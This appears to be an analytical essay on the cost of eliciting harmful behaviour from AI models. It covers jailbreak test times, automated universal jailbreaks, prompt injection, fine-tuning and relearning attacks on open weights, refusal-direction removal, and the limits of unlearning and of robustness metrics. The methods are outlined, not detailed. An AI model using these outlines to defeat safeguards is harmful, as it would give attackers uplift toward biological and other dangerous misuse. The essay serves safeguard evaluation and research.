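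Protection can vary widely within a single model. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes tests in which jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The UK AI Security Institute explains that some monitoring models cover only one category of request, and that categories with few harmless uses are easier to block.

The hours an expert tester needs are an imperfect measure of how hard an attack would be for an outsider. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave the institute's testers prototypes of its safeguards, let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some of its enforcement. Someone without this help would probably need longer. But seven hours of work would hardly deter a determined group. The argument for hosted models therefore relies heavily on monitoring and bans, and a test with enforcement partly switched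 off cannot measure how well those work.

### How the cost falls

The main objection to relying on the difficulty of elicitation is that attacks get easier. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's testers using a program to send thousands of prompts to a system that had refused a dangerous request, until it gave detailed instructions. With such a program, an attack may take computing time instead of hours of expert work.

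Defenders can automate their search too. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100, a common AI chip, to look for universal jailbreaks. *OpenAI unveils GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against attacks* (Tarre, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to find weaknesses automatically. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6 against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a model reads while working, such as a web page.

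It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from automation. The defender can search before release and fix what it finds, but the attacker needs only one method that the defender missed. More capable models do not seem to resist attacks better by default. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance. The institute concludes that the developer's effort matters most.

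Attackers can also share what they find. The jailbreak that took ten minutes used a publicly known vulnerability, so somebody else had already done most of the work. If a thousand people used an attack that took seven hours to develop, the development time would come to about 25 seconds each. A provider can limit this by fixing the vulnerability, if it learns of the attack and the fix works. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak, but according to The Decoder, the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

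Once a model's weights are released, the provider cannot watch users, close accounts or fix copies people have already downloaded. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Keeping the best models closed is only a temporary solution, because the cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, as the UK AI Security Institute notes.

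The institute answers that safeguards can give defenders time to prepare. It uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the period between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it easily. During that period, software companies could, for example, fix security holes that a new model can find. On this view, a high cost of elicitation is enough if it lasts until other protections are ready. This claim is weaker than saying the model is safe, and the extra time is less useful against dangers that nobody knows how to prepare for.

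### Whether data is the barrier to attacks on weights

An attacker who has the weights needs suitable training data and computing power, which is cheap. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on filtered models, the main fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. By this measure, even 10,000 steps of resistance offers little protection.

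O'Brien and colleagues suggest that data may be the real barrier. Their attack used documents that the creators of WMDP had already collected. The WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, but an attacker would pay less because that figure includes the tests. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require significant expert help. They add that truly dangerous material may be much harder to assemble than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute.

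But the difficulty of getting data protects only models that lack the knowledge. Five unrelated examples restored most of what RMU had suppressed in one model, and removing a model's refusal direction requires no harmful answers. A developer who releases weights therefore can't rely on this difficulty instead of making sure the knowledge is absent, because attackers face it only if the knowledge is already close to absent.

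Capable AI systems could make elicitation easier. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the questions about paper abstracts and the false documents in their experiments. The UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models beat PhD-level experts on its open-ended biology questions by up to 60%. In another of its studies, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with those who had only the internet.

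However, an AI system that will write accurate dangerous text already gives the attacker what they want, so they have little reason to fine-tune a filtered model on that text. If the system's safeguards hold, it will not write the text, but it could still help the attacker with tasks that look harmless, such as finding and sorting published papers. That help would save a lot of work if the necessary facts are in print, but much less if only people with laboratory experience know them.

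It is unknown how much effort AI help saves an attacker who is collecting data. O'Brien and colleagues say that even the basic relationship between the effort spent on data and the success of the attack is not well understood. Testers could measure it on a harmless subject by giving several teams different budgets, with and without AI help, and fine-tuning the same filtered model on what each team collects. If small budgets with AI help worked as well as large budgets without it, the need to collect data would be a weak barrier.

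### Whether removal is necessary or possible

In their survey, Ren and colleagues ask whether unlearning needs to remove knowledge or only suppress it. They classify gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO as methods meant to remove knowledge, and RMU, training on wrong answers and input filters as methods meant to suppress it. By this classification, if a relearning attack reveals that the knowledge is still there, gradient difference has failed at its purpose but RMU has not.

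The way a method works can also rule out removal. Developers often apply unlearning through LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen. Ren and colleagues point out that this cannot erase what those weights contain, even if the training objective is designed for removal.

The survey leaves open whether true removal is possible. No theory guarantees that existing methods achieve it in language models, and no test can conclusively confirm it. To achieve it, a developer would have to trace how the forget set influenced billions of weights, then reverse that influence without damaging anything else. In one experiment in the survey, unlearning worked just as well when it changed randomly selected regions of a network as when it changed regions chosen for their link to the forget set. This makes it doubtful that developers can locate a fact in the network and simply delete it.

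Ren and colleagues conclude that suppression without removal may be enough for many commercial products, as long as the model does not reproduce the material under expected conditions of use. They still want removal to be a central goal of research. Their standard is reasonable for accidental leaks, but an attacker looks for conditions that the developer did not expect. They also describe an experiment in which prompts with optimized endings recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

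If someone has a legal right to have their data erased, making the data hard to elicit does not satisfy the request, even if no attacker would ever think it worth extracting. The survey found no commercial product that explicitly offered unlearning, so companies had not yet had to show in practice which standard they would meet.

### Measuring whether a safeguard is strong enough

Any claim that a behavior is hard enough to elicit requires a way to measure the difficulty. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on language models lacks clear definitions of both success and the permitted attacks. Earlier work on image classifiers had both. An attacker could change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, often 8/255 of its range, and succeeded if the classifier chose the wrong label. Researchers still have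 not solved the problem of defending against these attacks after a decade of work.

With language models, people disagree about which answers are harmful, and almost any input counts as a legitimate attack. An automated judge does not resolve the disagreement about harm. Rando and colleagues give the extreme case of a defense that runs the same judge and blocks every answer it flags as unsafe. This defense would get a perfect score even if the judge missed many harmful answers. Results for hosted models are also hard to reproduce, because providers change their systems without announcing it.

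The same vagueness affects attempts to make models resist fine-tuning. Taken literally, resistance is impossible, because anyone with the weights can change them. A change matters only if it teaches the model something useful without ruining its other abilities, and Rando and colleagues note that both conditions are hard to quantify. A comparison model that was never trained on the targeted knowledge would help with part of this problem, but testers would still need to determine which knowledge is dangerous.

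In principle, attacks and mathematical proofs can limit the worst case from both sides:

worst result found by an attack ≤ true worst case ≤ limit established by a proof

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is difficult for language models. Most methods of proof did not scale even to large collections of images, and automated attacks on language models are weak. With image classifiers, testers could check an attack by removing its limits. An attacker who can replace the whole picture should always succeed, so if the attack still failed, something was wrong with the test. Attacks on language models can fail even without limits, so this check does not work for them.

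They recommend working on narrower problems and testing each type of harm separately. Some tests, for example, count both dangerous instructions and copyright violations in one score, but some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing copyrighted text. A low score may then reflect a developer's choice rather than a weak safeguard.

Measuring effort in expert hours and dollars partly answers this complaint, because people can compare those units with an attacker's resources. But the results still depend on what testers count as success. The UK AI Security Institute warns that its times are for getting a model to comply with harmful requests, and don't show whether the answers are accurate or usable by a novice. Seven hours of work could therefore produce a dangerous procedure or a confident but useless one.

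Others see the lack of precise definitions as less of an obstacle. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the view that a complex system of defenses may be secure enough even if each part works only some of the time. A developer can test that view by stating in advance which attackers the system should stop, how much they can spend, and what chance of a successful attack is acceptable, then measuring the system against those criteria.
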